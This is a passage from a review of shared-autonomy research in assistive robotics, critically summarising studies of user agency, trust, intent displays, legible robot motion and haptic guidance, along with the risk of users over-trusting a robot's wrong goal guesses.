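After these tests, Collier and colleagues gave the same participants a dial they could turn at any time to set the robot's weight. Each person made eight recorded grasps, four of a water bottle and four of a golf ball on a tee. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

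People turned the help off in only 4.7% of the 192 attempts, fewer than we would expect if they mainly wanted to protect their sense of agency. That is nine attempts, which could all have come from two people. In about 20% of attempts, they set the robot's weight close to 1. In just over half, the average weight stayed near 0.5, where the dial started, so many people may have left it alone. Only 15.6% of attempts included a change large enough for people to notice. The researchers suspect that using the dial during a grasp took too much attention. The results suggest that people can lose some agency to a robot and still want its help, but they can't show that people wanted exactly half the control.

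*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports a similar result. Its 30 participants, healthy adults with an average age of 31, worked in 15 pairs in a simulated kitchen. They generally preferred full automation, in which they chose only the food and drink. Full automation also had the lowest workload and the highest usability (p < 0.001 against each of the other modes). Workload did not differ significantly between the shared mode and assisted teleoperation.

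Autonomy level had a small effect on agency. It affected the score for feeling in control (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference was between the shared mode and full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness, the other half of the questionnaire, did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.60).

*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026), a news report on this study, gives it a different emphasis, reporting task success of 80% with shared autonomy and 66.7% with full automation. If each pair counted once in each mode, 12 pairs succeeded with shared autonomy and 10 with full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

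The modes also used different input devices. In the shared mode, people picked an object by looking at it, and the software read their brain signals only to choose an action. In full automation, they picked the meal itself with brain signals, which are much noisier than gaze. A wrong item on the table counted as a failure, so the lower success rate may reflect the input device more than the amount of automation. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* warns against treating its findings as a general ranking of autonomy levels. Its shared mode also did not have to infer a goal from steering.

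### Who decides and who moves

Yang and colleagues showed 21 people aged 18 to 34 a video of a real household robot, then asked them to imagine four such robots. None of the four used shared autonomy, and no participant operated a robot. From the answers, the researchers built a statistical model of how much agency each robot would give its user, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Imagined robot | Predicted agency |
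|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts alone after learning from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| It acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

The robot that the user had taught acted alone, but it scored well above the one that a professional steered. For people who trusted the professional, the predicted score for the professional's robot rose to 2.6. Who decides what the robot does seems to matter at least as much as whether a person is moving it. This fits Kim, Anthis and Sebo's argument that a robot can be more involved without the human being less involved.

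But the descriptions also differed in other ways. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, and that the manufacturer's robot might start chores without a command. Some of the gap between the two robots may come from the chance to intervene, or from dislike of a robot that starts work unasked.

People's preferences also depended on the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred one of the two robots that act alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last. People with severe motor impairments would find steering the hardest of these options, so they might need another way to keep control of the decision, such as confirming the robot's choice before it acts.

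### Five reasons to push back

When someone reaching for a cup feels the robot pull the hand to one side, they may push back for any of the reasons in this table. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Why the user resists | What should help |
|---|---|
| The movement is unexpected | Showing it in advance |
| The robot has guessed the wrong goal | Better inference, or showing the guess so that the user can correct it |
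| The goal is right, but the user wants another route or grasp | A cost function that matches how the user likes to move |
| The user wants to do the moving | Less assistance |
| The user hasn't learned how the assistance behaves | Practice |

Wrong guesses cause some of the resistance. Users of the aggressive robot in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment stopped trusting it once it had gone wrong. But users can resist help even when the robot guesses correctly. In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, users' sense of agency fell although the robot always had the right goal, and one user in the grasping experiment wanted to reach the right object by a different route from the robot's.

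Several findings suggest that loss of control doesn't fully explain why some users resist help. Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment didn't notice when the robot took over, and people in the experiment by Genua and colleagues felt about equally in control whether the robot did much of the work or little of it. Collier and colleagues also cite experiments outside assistive robotics in which more automation increased people's sense of agency. A mismatch between what people expect and what the robot does may therefore matter more than how much of the work it does. But other students in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment chose the less helpful mode to feel more in control, so some people do seem to value steering for its own sake.

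Lack of practice is the hardest explanation to rule out, since most of these experiments lasted a single session. Collier and colleagues trained their participants on the arm and the assistance beforehand, and agency still fell, so complete unfamiliarity can't be the reason. But preferences can change over a longer period, as they did for one of the care-home residents in the wheelchair study.

The experiments that show people what the robot is about to do can help to separate unexpected movement from doubt about the goal.

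### Showing the goal or the path

*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020) used an augmented reality headset, which adds virtual images to the wearer's view of the room. The software inferred the user's goal with a noisy-rational model that treated each possible grasp of an object separately, and it began to assist when one object's probability passed 50%.

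They divided 27 people into three groups. One group saw no display of the robot's plans. Another saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred was the goal. The third also saw virtual copies of the robot's hand along its intended path, in addition to the sphere. Everyone wore the headset and picked up four objects with direct teleoperation, then with robot weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99 in random order.

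| Average with assistance | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the movement without user input | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Usability (0–100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

Compared with no display, showing the goal and path together significantly increased hands-off time (p = 0.010) and predictability (p = 0.031). Showing the goal alone did not significantly change either (p = 0.694 and p = 0.992). The differences in usability were not significant (p = 0.181), but with so few people in each group, a real difference of 14 points could easily go undetected.

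This supports the idea that people keep steering because they don't know how the robot will move, even when they can see its goal. A robot arm may first swing away from an object to get around the limits of its joints, and a user who sees only the goal may take this for a mistake. People may also have let go of the controls to look at the path display, which would have increased hands-off time.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, reached a different result with simpler displays. They added feedback to their group's earlier camera-based system, in four forms:

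- A single box on a tablet marked the object the robot had inferred.
- Boxes marked every candidate, each with its name and the robot's confidence.
- A voice named the object whenever the guess changed.
- A voice named every object with a confidence above 40% and gave the percentages.

Twenty-five people, average age 28, used each of these, as well as the same assistance without feedback and direct teleoperation. They put bottles and condiments on shelves and sorted items for recycling from a more cluttered table.

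All four forms increased alignment, the share of time the robot's guess matched the object the user was supposed to move (p < 0.05 in both tasks). The guess also switched less often (p < 0.01). None of the four did significantly better than the others, so showing one object was enough.

The software inferred the goal the same way with and without feedback, so the improvement must have come from the users, who could see a wrong guess and steer differently to change it. This is another sign that people steer differently when a robot is assisting them. It also suggests that people will try to communicate their goal to the robot when they can see its guess.

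Belsare and colleagues call the switches "corrective inputs", which is misleading because they counted changes in the software's guess, not pushes on the joystick. A user who struggled against a steady wrong guess would have made no corrections by this count. The measure shows that the guess became more stable, which is useful, but not that people worked less. None of the study's seven hypotheses concerned workload.

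The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. When users can see the robot's guess, they can notice a wrong one and fix it, which was the main benefit in the 2026 study. To let go of the joystick, users also need confidence in how the robot will reach the goal. The 2026 study couldn't test this because neither of its richer displays showed the path.

### Better coordination, mixed trust

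Feedback improved trust much less than it improved alignment. Belsare and colleagues compared trust with and without each of the four forms of feedback in both tasks. Only one of the eight comparisons was significant after correction. In the sorting task, the single box raised trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7 (p = 0.033).

They conclude that trust depends on the task as well as the feedback, but the evidence for this is thin. The same box raised average trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, and the study may have been too small to confirm that gain.

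In each task, 88% of participants chose one of the four forms of feedback as their favourite, compared with about 67% expected if they had chosen at random among the six options. Only 4% chose direct teleoperation for shelving and 8% for sorting. However, participants knew which version they were using and may have guessed that the researchers hoped feedback would help.

How much information participants wanted depended on the task. For shelving, 52% preferred the boxes with names and confidence and 24% preferred the single box. On the cluttered table, the preference reversed, to 16% and 48%. One participant said they hadn't looked at the labels or numbers in that task.

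Participants said they understood and trusted the robot more with visual feedback than with speech (p = 0.001 for each). Long spoken reports were especially unpopular, and one participant couldn't concentrate on the task because of them. A few preferred the short spoken cue because they could keep looking at the objects. That could matter more for someone who can't easily turn their head towards a tablet.

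### Movement that reveals the guess

A robot can also show its guess through the way it moves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use the noisy-rational model in reverse to do this. Their software treats a possible robot movement as if a user had made it, then checks how clearly it would point to the inferred goal $g^*$ instead of the most similar alternative:

$$L(a) = \log P(a \mid g^*) - \log \max_{g \ne g^*} P(a \mid g)$$

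The robot chooses the movement with the highest value of

$$\lambda L(a) - (\text{distance left to } g^*)$$

When λ is zero, it takes the shortest path. A larger λ makes it accept a longer path that shows its guess more clearly.

In the two-goal example, suppose the robot has inferred that the goal is B. With a rationality coefficient of 1, $L$ is 0.82 for moving one unit straight towards B and 1.18 for moving one unit to the right. The sideways move leaves the hand 0.47 units farther from B than the straight move does, so the rule selects it only when λ is above about 1.3. The robot is then exaggerating its movement for the user, just as a user might exaggerate to help the robot tell A from B.

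Twenty people tried this on a screen with two targets so close together that the direct route revealed little about the robot's guess. The researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked whether the robot had understood and which target it had inferred. Without exaggeration, people thought the robot had understood in 38% of attempts and named its target correctly in 54%, which is about chance. With moderate exaggeration (a moderate λ), both figures rose to 96%.

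A higher λ raised both to 99% and made the movement seem more intuitive, but it did not improve ratings of collaboration. Some people found the robot too assertive at this setting even though they knew what it was going to do, so knowing this doesn't remove every objection.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Compared with the shortest path, the exaggerated movement changed the averages as follows:

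| Average | Shortest path | Exaggerated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 5.08 | 8.25 |
| Collaboration (1–10) | 5.28 | 8.17 |
| Joystick effort | 19.96 | 14.50 |
| Duration | 9.91 s | 11.13 s |

All four differences were significant (p ≤ 0.004). Joystick effort fell by 27%, although people spent 12% longer on the task. If effort is an average over each attempt, as it was in the screen study, total effort fell by only about 18%. People were slower with the assistance they rated more highly, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. The experiment did not measure trust or the feeling of control.

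### Guidance that the user can feel

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, make the arm respond differently in different directions. A force added to the blended command has a strength of

$$d_1 \pm d_2 \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the user's push and the direction the robot favours. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the sign is minus and the force resists movement. With $d_1$ at 2 and $d_2$ at 1, the resistance is 1 if the user pushes the robot's way, 2 at right angles to it and 3 directly against it. Once confidence passes a threshold, the sign becomes plus, and the force drives the hand towards the commanded position. It is then strongest when the user agrees with the robot. On each side of the threshold, the difference between directions grows as confidence rises, but it drops back to zero at the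 threshold itself.

Twelve people, nine with a background in robotics, used the arm to pick up stationery. In some attempts they kept to one object, and in others they switched goals when they heard a sound, either once or back and forth. They tried direct teleoperation, ordinary shared autonomy and the guided version, with a game controller and with a device that can push back against the hand.

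The guided version was significantly faster than the other two and reduced the disagreement between the user's commands and the robot's. Ordinary shared autonomy did not significantly reduce disagreement compared with direct teleoperation, and it did worse when people went back and forth between objects. Participants rated the guided version higher for usability and on the single question about trust, and 10 of the 12 preferred it overall.

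These gains are hard to attribute to communication, because the added force also helps move the arm and steers it away from positions where it would lose some freedom of movement. Users can disagree with the robot less because they understand it or because going along with it is easier, even when its guess is wrong.

### When users trust a wrong guess

Most of this research studies how to get users to accept help. But a display that makes people more willing to give up control is dangerous if they also give it up when the robot is wrong. A high trust rating doesn't rule this out, because in the bottle experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people trusted a robot that had led many of them away from their first choice.

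None of the four studies of communication measured over-trust directly. Brooks and Szafir came close by recording how long people kept their hands off the controls, but they calculated this only for successful grasps and did not separate right guesses from wrong ones. The rise in hands-off time from 33% to 58% is good when the robot is heading for the right object, but it would be a problem if it were just as large when the robot was heading for the wrong one. The number of failed grasps did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.353), which is mildly reassuring.

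The higher alignment in the study by Belsare and colleagues also suggests that people used the feedback to catch mistakes. But alignment was averaged over the whole task, so people could still have accepted the wrong object a few times after seeing a confident display.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident wrong guesses. Such guesses must have been rare in their screen study, because with exaggerated movement, people both thought the robot had understood them and named its target correctly in at least 92% of attempts. Liu and colleagues warn that exaggerated movement could make a wrong guess more obvious but also harder to ignore.

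The settings of their system show how both can happen. The user's weight starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.2 when confidence is high and the robot is close to its goal. At that point, a user who notices a wrong guess and pushes directly away at full speed still moves towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed, until the pushing changes the software's estimate of the goal. If the user lets go, the robot takes over completely. The guidance force of Chen and colleagues has a similar weakness. At full confidence, it disappears when the user pushes directly against the robot's guess, so the user gets the least help with a correction when confidence is highest.

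A direct test would have the robot make some confident wrong guesses and compare how quickly people correct them with and without a display. It would also have to check whether people notice the errors. Liu and colleagues' question about which target the robot has inferred could help distinguish users who believe the robot is right from those who know it is wrong but are too tired to correct it.
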